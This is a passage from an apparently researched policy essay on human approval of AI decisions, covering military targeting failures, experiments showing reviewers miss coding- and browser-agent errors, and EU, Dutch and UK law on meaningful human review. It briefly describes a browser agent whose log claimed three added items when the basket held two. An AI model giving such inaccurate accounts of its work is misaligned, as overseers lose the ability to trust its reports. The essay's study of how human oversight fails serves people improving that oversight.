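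A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. The Pentagon's own inquiry could test that finding, but O'Connor reported on 26 November, nine months after the strike, that the Pentagon had still not published the inquiry. In 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to give details of the operation in which an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul.

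### The September hearing

Members of Congress took up the wider problem on 16 September at a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which made no finding on Minab. The five witnesses included two from human rights groups and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official. Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

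Feldstein told O'Connor in November that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. Because software now does so much of the work of combining that intelligence, a flaw in its design can affect many recommendations at once. For example, a fault in how software treats old records could mislabel every converted barracks in the country, whereas a tired analyst might mislabel one building.

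Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies the existing process can make the same errors faster. His view fits the record at Minab well, although both he and Feldstein offered expert opinion, not new evidence about the strike.

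Since Minab, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software can compare old and new photographs of thousands of buildings far faster than people can. The danger is that the targeting software and the verification software will draw on the same faulty records.

### Drones that lose their operators

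Radio jamming has been the main reason for giving drones more autonomy in Ukraine. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video feed, but often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres, when jammers are close or the drone drops below the horizon. Engineers have responded with software for the final approach. The pilot finds a target and marks it on screen, and the drone then tracks it and steers into it, even if the link fails.

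In a March 2025 CSIS report, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation of this kind could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. On those figures, a unit needs one or two drones to destroy a vehicle instead of eight or nine. The estimates come from the systems' makers and users, who both want more funding, but the estimates explain why the technology has spread so quickly.

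Such a drone can comply with an approval rule, and count as semi-autonomous under the American directive, even though the pilot cannot withdraw the approval. If a civilian car pulls up beside the marked truck, or the software loses the truck behind smoke and locks onto something else, the pilot may not see it and cannot stop the strike. The strike usually follows approval within seconds, which limits how much can change, but a longer-range drone with the same design would allow more time for something to go wrong.

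In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported a claim by the Ukrainian manufacturer Saker that its Scout drone had found and attacked vehicles without human involvement, on a small scale. A human approval rule would forbid such attacks. Neither Ukraine nor Russia publishes records showing how often drones select their own targets or how often they hit the wrong one.

### What an approval rule would have changed

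The table sets out the five failures, or alleged failures, for which there is enough detail to compare the human role.

| Case | Human approval of the attack? | Time to decide | What went wrong | Would an approval rule have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Yes | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Crew misread correct data under stress | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes | About a minute | Software misclassified the aircraft, and the crew had little else to check | No |
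| Hornet, 2003 | Apparently not for the shot itself | Unclear | False track, with the system in automatic mode | Possibly |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Yes, by the officers' account | About 20 seconds | The check could not detect most kinds of error | No |
| Minab, 2026 | Probably | Unknown | Outdated records that nobody corrected | No |

The Hornet's pilot was the only casualty whom an approval rule might have saved. A rule requiring a specific order to fire would have given the officer another chance to question the track. The pilot might still have died, since ten days earlier another crew had looked at a false track and approved the shot.

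The other cases call for different remedies. The crew of the Vincennes needed the aircraft's altitude on the large screen and practice at doubting their first impression. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed communications, a working transponder on the aircraft and training on false alarms. If the account of Lavender is right, the officers needed evidence about who each man was, and two minutes looking at the same screen would have helped only if that evidence was on it. At Minab, someone needed to compare the file with a recent photograph.

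In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), former US Army officer Ray Ramos describes a similar failure that involved no targeting software. In Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos argues that people should keep the decision to kill, but he thinks a system that flagged contradictions between sources might have changed the result. His case suggests that an approver benefits most from a source that can contradict the others.

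Lawmakers could write some of these remedies as fixed rules. A rule might forbid a planned attack on a building until someone has compared the building's file with an image from the past month. Unlike a rule that only requires approval, it would specify part of what the approver must find out, and an inspector could check the image's date. It would suit planned strikes on fixed targets but would be useless to a Patriot crew with a minute to act. The existing American judgment standard would not have helped much at Minab either, since it arguably does not cover targeting software.

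### What the record leaves out

These cases are a poor guide to how often human approval works, because there is usually no inquiry when an officer sees a playground on the screen and refuses a strike. In one famous refusal, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, but the public learned of it only in the 1990s. Military logs may contain thousands of less dramatic refusals, which would count in favour of an approval rule.

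Secrecy makes the gap worse. Shabibi reports that the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Project Maven's algorithms aided is still classified. The military itself may sometimes not know which strikes used AI. According to Tech Policy Press, when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US defense department said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Without knowing which strikes used AI, nobody can compare them with strikes that didn't, let alone compare strikes that people reviewed quickly with those they reviewed slowly.

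Shabibi tries to compare civilian harm over time in Somalia, where the Pentagon introduced Maven in December 2017, and finds that harm increased, with no evidence that the technology reduced it. This weakens claims that AI had already made targeting more precise, but it does not show that AI caused the increase. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, and more strikes would probably kill more civilians whatever software the analysts used. To separate the two possible causes, a researcher would need the military's records of which strikes used Maven, who approved each one and how long they took.

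## Experiments on people who approve machine decisions

Experiments can measure how many errors an approver misses, which combat records do not show. In recent experiments with AI agents, reviewers missed many errors but often felt sure of their work.

### Checking what an agent has done

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 Python programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks (39%). When they didn't fix it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 about 80% of the time.

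In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum, but often it could not have exposed the defect. For example, one billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, programmers produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

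These programmers averaged almost six minutes on tasks where they missed the defect, whereas the company reviewer in the earlier cost example had 30 seconds per action and caught half the harm. But 39% is not a general catch rate, because the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort.

A clearer display may not make people much more accurate at checking an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster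 with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With 12 people, the study could have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

### Professionals with an AI adviser

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then see an AI system's answer with its cited sources, and then keep or change their original answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

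When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, she kept her answer in 23 of 25 cases if she thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the citations themselves, so a doctor who was already changing her mind may have read the source more generously. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that attaching evidence to each recommendation would fix review.

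Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct a discriminatory system (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In summer 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a "generic" AI that used both. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

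The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which favoured men. But even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though following the AI would have earned most of them more money. The researchers therefore call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment, rather than automation bias.

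So a reviewer can distrust a system and still adopt its bias. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The participants had more power than most approvers because they made the choice themselves. In follow-up interviews, some asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, which a judgment standard without worked examples would not provide.

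### Earlier experiments and what has changed since

Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its directive, has also studied automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, he and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

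Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at the West Point military academy and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the earlier sample. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimate that wrong AI advice changed the cadets' answers 8.3% of the time and the public's answers 18.2% of the time.

Training may explain the gap, but skill at the task may too. In practice rounds the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, hardly better than guessing, though the researchers adjusted for this. They also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups. That figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include trials in which a participant had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

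*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest comparison, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

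Across all the experiments, combining people and AI helped when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46) and hurt when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

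Later research has mostly confirmed this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis almost entirely of newer studies on generative AI, again finds that people do better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in medical trials up to 2026, in which doctors with AI did not necessarily outperform the AI alone.

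*AutoAnalysis* also links better results to dividing the work between people and AI. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, which is too few to show much. If the link holds, lawmakers have some reason to reserve particular decisions for people instead of having them approve everything.

As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, and a human approver will lower average accuracy on them. A lawmaker might still require human approval, because these averages mostly treat all errors alike and she might accept a few more small mistakes to prevent one disaster.

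### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can make people follow wrong advice or overlook a problem that the machine did not flag, but most of the experiments measure only how often people follow wrong advice. An approval rule is weak against overlooked problems because the approver sees only what the system submits. A judgment standard can cover these problems if someone thinks to look for them. Automation bias weakens both approval rules and judgment standards when the only safeguard is a person looking at a recommendation, but a standard also lets an organisation use other safeguards, such as giving an agent fewer powers.

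The experiments may also understate how biased approvers would be under an approval rule. The doctors, the cadets and the public all answered before they saw the machine's advice, whereas an approver usually sees the machine's proposal first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people agree with an AI more readily when they see its decision before forming their own.

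Rare errors are easier to miss even without machine advice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* recounts a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in half the images, 16% when it appeared in a tenth and 30% when it appeared in a hundredth. Experts have the same problem. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that when most scans were healthy, clinicians missed cancers that they found when half the scans showed cancer.

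This counts mainly against broad approval rules. In the earlier cost example, two of an agent's 1,000 daily actions were harmful, a lower rate than any in that laboratory test. By contrast, a third of the programmers' tasks contained a silent defect. Searching an image differs from judging a payment, so the numbers may not carry over. But a rule that sends every harmless action to a reviewer makes the harmful ones rarer in her queue, while a narrow rule or a well-applied standard can send her actions that are more likely to be harmful.

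The experimental evidence on fatigue is weak. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve, but it reports no experiment. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased the effort of understanding code, because people had to check the AI as well as read the program, which makes fatigue plausible. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved, from fixing 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, but six tasks are much less work than a week of approvals. If fatigue is serious, it harms an approval rule more than a flexible standard, because the rule fixes how many approvals people must give but not how many people must share them. An organisation under a standard can limit reviewers' workload, though it can also decide that having one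 tired reviewer is appropriate.

Time pressure may make errors worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 estimates from tissue samples with AI help. In 38 of them, about 7%, they dropped a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. The rate was the same with and without time pressure, but under pressure their estimates were further from the truth. With so few cases, this is weak evidence. Time pressure is a problem for both legal forms because a bare approval rule sets no minimum time, and under a flexible standard an emergency can justify a very quick look like the one the Patriot crews had.

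Shared responsibility could in theory lower effort, because each person may assume that another will catch any mistakes. There is little direct evidence of this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that searching in pairs did not improve the detection of rare targets, but this does not prove that either person tried less. One of the programmers shared the job with software rather than another person, and assumed the code was correct once his tests and the automatic checks had passed.

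An approval rule has an advantage here if it names one person. The Pentagon's standard spreads the duty over many people, so each can rely on the others. But an approval rule that requires five signatures could create the same problem.

### What has improved review

The best supported remedy is to require people to decide before they see the machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that this makes them rely less on wrong advice. Explanations can make people rely on a machine more, unless checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Deciding first is practical for a loan officer, who can assess an application in a few minutes, but not for someone reviewing a thousand lines of an agent's code, because having to write her own version first would remove most of the reason for using the agent.

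A person who approves a machine's commands could predict what each command will do before confirming it. AI Village, a group that hosts AI security research, describes a pilot that compares this method with ordinary confirmation. The pilot includes planted misbehaviour, such as hidden changes to a command, and has no published results yet.

Giving approvers more time helps less reliably. The programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but part of that difference is the time it takes to make the fix. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A law requiring at least 30 seconds per approval might therefore add waiting time without helping approvers catch many more errors.

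The same summary covers seven attempts to reduce missed targets. Only one worked, inserting short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had found them, but it also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not detect more than double screening, in which two people examine each scan. Planting errors still helps a company learn what its reviewers miss, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends it for that purpose. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's load and having humans review only riskier actions. These are proposals, and no experiment in this group has isolated the effect of giving reviewers fewer cases.

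The programmers saw their results after three tasks, and this feedback probably contributed to their improvement, though practice may explain some of it. A visible failure also seemed to make them more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the effect needs a larger test.

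Personal accountability seems to increase effort, but the evidence comes from interviews. One engineer in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described checking AI output line by line because she was accountable for it, and said the work had become harder. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed fewer rare targets when they cared about the task itself or when researchers gave them false feedback. A company probably could not keep giving its reviewers false feedback for long.

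### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green argued that such policies can do harm even when people obey them. He cited evidence that people are poor at catching a machine's errors. If a law still presents human oversight as the safeguard, he argued, an agency can adopt a flawed system that the public would otherwise have rejected. When the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who approved the decision.

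Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this diagnosis but think better design could help. They ask developers to build in deliberate pauses, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep up their skills. These proposals are sensible, but plausible designs can fail, as with the interface that made people faster but no more accurate.

Testing the reviewers is a stronger reply. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts a checklist, which might include whether a stop button exists, with a trial in which overseers watch a system and researchers count the errors they catch. An agency that had to publish the results of such a trial could not use a reviewer's signature as proof of safety. Green would similarly make agencies show evidence that oversight works before they adopt a system.

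Another possible reply to Green is that imperfect review is better than none, since the programmers did fix 39% of the silent defects. A weak reviewer does prevent some harm if the agency would have bought the system anyway, but the public may be worse off if the promise of a reviewer persuaded the agency to buy a system it would otherwise have refused. Green's objection applies to both legal forms, although "a person approved every decision" probably reassures the public more than "we exercised appropriate judgment".

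### A trial of the two legal forms

Hardly any studies have directly compared flexible judgment standards with fixed approval rules. The experiments in this section test how people carry out approvals, whereas a judgment standard works largely through managers, who decide what to review and how. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks.

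*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison. It tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 people. When people supervised through a plan, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping those that occurred. This suggests that the stage at which people exercise control matters, but it does not show which stage an organisation would choose if the law left the choice open.

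A trial could put 200 accounts teams in charge of a simulated payments agent for ten working days. Each team would have a manager and several reviewers, and the agent would take 1,000 actions a day, two of them harmful. Researchers would randomly assign the teams to four groups of 50.

| Group | Legal duty | Who checks compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rule | A person approves every payment | An auditor, who looks for a name beside each one |
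| Self-judged standard | The team keeps "appropriate" human judgment over the agent | The team's own manager |
| Inspected standard | The same duty | An outside inspector, who can fine the team |
| No duty | None | Nobody |

Teams would keep any money they saved on reviewing but pay for only a tenth of the harm, so they would face the same temptation as a real company. On the sixth day, the harmful actions would switch from bad payments to altered bank details, which the approval rule does not cover. If standards adapt better, teams under a standard should notice the switch sooner than teams under the rule. Researchers would measure the harm that teams failed to stop, the time they spent reviewing and the number of harmless actions they blocked.

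Each group would face 1,000 harmful actions in total. If teams differed widely in skill (a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same team), the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about five percentage points. With that error, a difference between one group catching 40% of harmful actions and another catching 50% would barely be statistically significant, so a smaller trial would be a poor guide for lawmakers.

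Two weeks is too short for courts or regulators to settle the meaning of "appropriate". Researchers could imitate that process by giving half the inspected teams a file of earlier inspectors' decisions. If those teams did better than the other half, the result would support Kaplow's view that published decisions make a standard work more like a rule.

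## Civilian laws on automated decisions and how courts have read them

Since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in 2018, European courts and regulators have been judging whether human review is real. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A typical example is a lender's software refusing an online application. The word "solely" causes most of the difficulty, because a company with a person somewhere in the process can claim that the article doesn't apply.

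### Article 22 and its exceptions

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The court listed three conditions for the prohibition to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

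A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person affected obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore works like an approval rule for some decisions, because a human has to take part in each one. Other decisions may be fully automated, and a human has to review them only if the person affected asks.

Review on request is selective review in which the people affected choose the cases. They often know things the company doesn't, such as that a debt on file belongs to someone with the same name. But a refused applicant who never learns that software made the decision won't ask for a review, and people rarely contest mistakes in their own favour. The reviewer also needs "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", according to European guidelines quoted by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

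Article 22 also gives companies a reason to add a nominal approver. If that person's involvement counts, the company needs no exception and avoids the GDPR's specific duty to explain the logic of a solely automated decision. Because an approval costing a few cents could spare the company both burdens, courts have had to examine what the approver actually does.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

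On that view, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked. The CJEU thought this would leave a gap in legal protection and encourage companies to circumvent Article 22. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

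A computer had plainly produced the score, so the judges did not examine any bank employee's work or set a test for real human review. The result depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. If a bank's staff regularly lent to people with poor scores, a court might reach a different conclusion.

Still, under the ruling, a company that sells scores can no longer avoid the rules on automated decisions by pointing to the bank clerk who makes the final decision, if the clerk nearly always follows the score. The Pentagon's directive arguably leaves a similar gap open for software that only recommends targets.

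Agreement rates are a crude measure of influence, since even a careful clerk will nearly always agree with a highly accurate score. The judges also didn't say how often a bank must follow a score before the score plays a determining role, so a lender whose staff depart from it in one case out of ten can't be sure whether it does. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) covers further cases on automated decisions that national courts have referred to the CJEU, and these may reduce the uncertainty.

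### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more directly at the reviewers in April 2023. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software checked for fraud using dozens of rules. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company said two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

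On paper this was a demanding approval rule, with two approvers and a duty to look for other evidence. A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021, but the appeal judges did not accept it for three of the drivers because Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the result. The company said its team in Kraków investigated every case by hand, but WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber did not show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and whose cases it had decided based on a conversation.

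The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the judges found it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview gives the reviewer a source of information that can contradict the software, though it doesn't prove that anyone listened. The approvers in the Tornado and Lavender cases largely lacked such a source.

The judges in effect required Uber to prove that the review was real. Only Uber had the records, so a driver could hardly have proved that it wasn't. This burden of proof makes the standard much stricter for a company that keeps poor records, even if its staff are conscientious.

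Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes the ruling as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" defence. The drivers still had trouble getting their information. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by ADCU, the union that backed the case.

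The Dutch legal scholar Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises another part of the ruling, which limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. But an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person really makes, and the person affected has just as much interest in knowing how it worked. The Austrian regulator had granted a request for an explanation of such a decision in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, drivers may also need the explanation to find out whether a person was involved, but they are entitled to it only if nobody was.

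### The fine of 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other account deactivations that took place between 2018 and 2022. More than 170 French drivers had complained. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that Uber's systems automatically suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some when ratings stayed low. Uber has since stopped the practices and appealed.

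In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention", so the Dutch regulator did not have to judge the quality of any review. Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

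If the €825 million fine survives the appeal, it will give companies that would rather not pay for reviewers a stronger financial reason to do so. At €20 per careful review, the same amount would pay for about 41 million reviews. But the fine may also encourage companies to buy the cheapest review they can defend, because having no review at all is the clearest way to lose a case.

Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch court document from 2026, concerns a collective action against Uber. A foundation claims that the company's software also breaks Article 22's prohibition when it sets a driver's pay for each trip and chooses who is offered the ride. No court has yet upheld these claims. If they succeed, Uber would need either an exception or a person to take part in each allocation, and passengers would be unwilling to wait for that review.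 Article 22 suits account closures much better, because they are rarer and a driver has more to lose.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but Parliament replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, British law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same definition now applies to law enforcement, under the amended provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

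The Act made the main question in the old case law explicit and made the answer matter less. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the solicitor Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A British lender can usually let software decide, as long as the lender tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

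British companies therefore have less reason than European ones to pretend that a person made a decision, because they can admit that software made it and pay staff to handle appeals. They still have some reason to pretend, since handling appeals costs more than having an employee click to approve each decision. People also lose the protection of human review before a decision takes effect. Someone who wins an appeal after three weeks may already have lost the flat she was trying to rent.

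The ICO has explained the new phrase in draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

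The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Occasional spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. Random sampling may reveal misclassified risks, but the unsampled decisions still do not count as human decisions. For organisations that want to avoid the safeguards, the draft has turned a flexible phrase into something close to an approval rule, with conditions on the quality of each approval.

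The UK Information Commissioner's Office doesn't count designing a system as human involvement in a decision such as refusing a credit card, because designers work long before anyone knows whom the decision will affect. The UK Ministry of Defence does accept early control, even over a weapon that may kill someone. The difference is partly justified, since a lender can usually pause for a review and a drone crew may lose its radio link. That justification is weaker for a planned strike on a building, which can also wait.

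If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, the ICO treats the software that rejects other cards as applying a human decision. This exemption covers only simple rules that don't evaluate a person. A system that weighs a tenant's payment history and ratings from former landlords makes its own decision, however carefully someone designed it.

The guidance is still unsettled. The ICO opened a consultation on 31 March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the result will inform a statutory code of practice on AI. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations specifying whether a given kind of case has meaningful human involvement, so they could replace parts of the standard with fixed rules without a new Act.

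Organisations' practice lags behind the guidance. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. These findings fit the prediction that organisations seldom judge their own oversight inadequate, although employers who talk to a regulator may not be typical.

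### Two forms in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains both a judgment standard and an approval rule. It requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. High-risk systems include many that score credit or manage workers, so the Act overlaps with Article 22 of the GDPR.

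Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. As in the Pentagon's directive, this duty falls mostly on designers. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

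Article 14(5) sets a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only checks whether someone is who they claim to be, such as when they unlock their phone.

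This kind of decision is easy to define in law, and a mistake can put an innocent person in a police cell. The value of a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers really judge "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, 9% get past both. If the same resemblance fools both of them, or the second can see that the first has confirmed the match, the figure could be close to 30%. Uber also had two people on each case, but the Amsterdam judges weren't persuaded that anyone had really reviewed the decision.

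The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Authorities are most likely to use remote identification in these fields, and a false match can do the most harm there. A government can therefore remove the rule in these fields through legislation, though it has to do so openly.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. The Act originally applied them from 2 August 2026, but the EU's amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery. Courts have therefore not had to enforce Article 14, but regulators already use it as a guide to the older law. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft on Article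 22 of the GDPR, cites Article 14 as clarifying the purpose of human involvement.

The Dutch authority's draft guidance on human intervention quotes a complaint that there are few precedents from the CJEU and national courts. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the final guidance came out in July 2025. Under it, assessors must consider all the relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. The British draft has a weaker requirement, that the reviewer consider the factors on which the decision was based. A reviewer who sees only the algorithm's inputs can catch an error in its reasoning, but would not learn, for example, that a tenant had withheld rent because her heating was broken.

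### The American federal standard

The US government has a judgment standard for its own civilian use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that human oversight, intervention and accountability are suitable for the use. They must also test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. Where appropriate, they must give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal.

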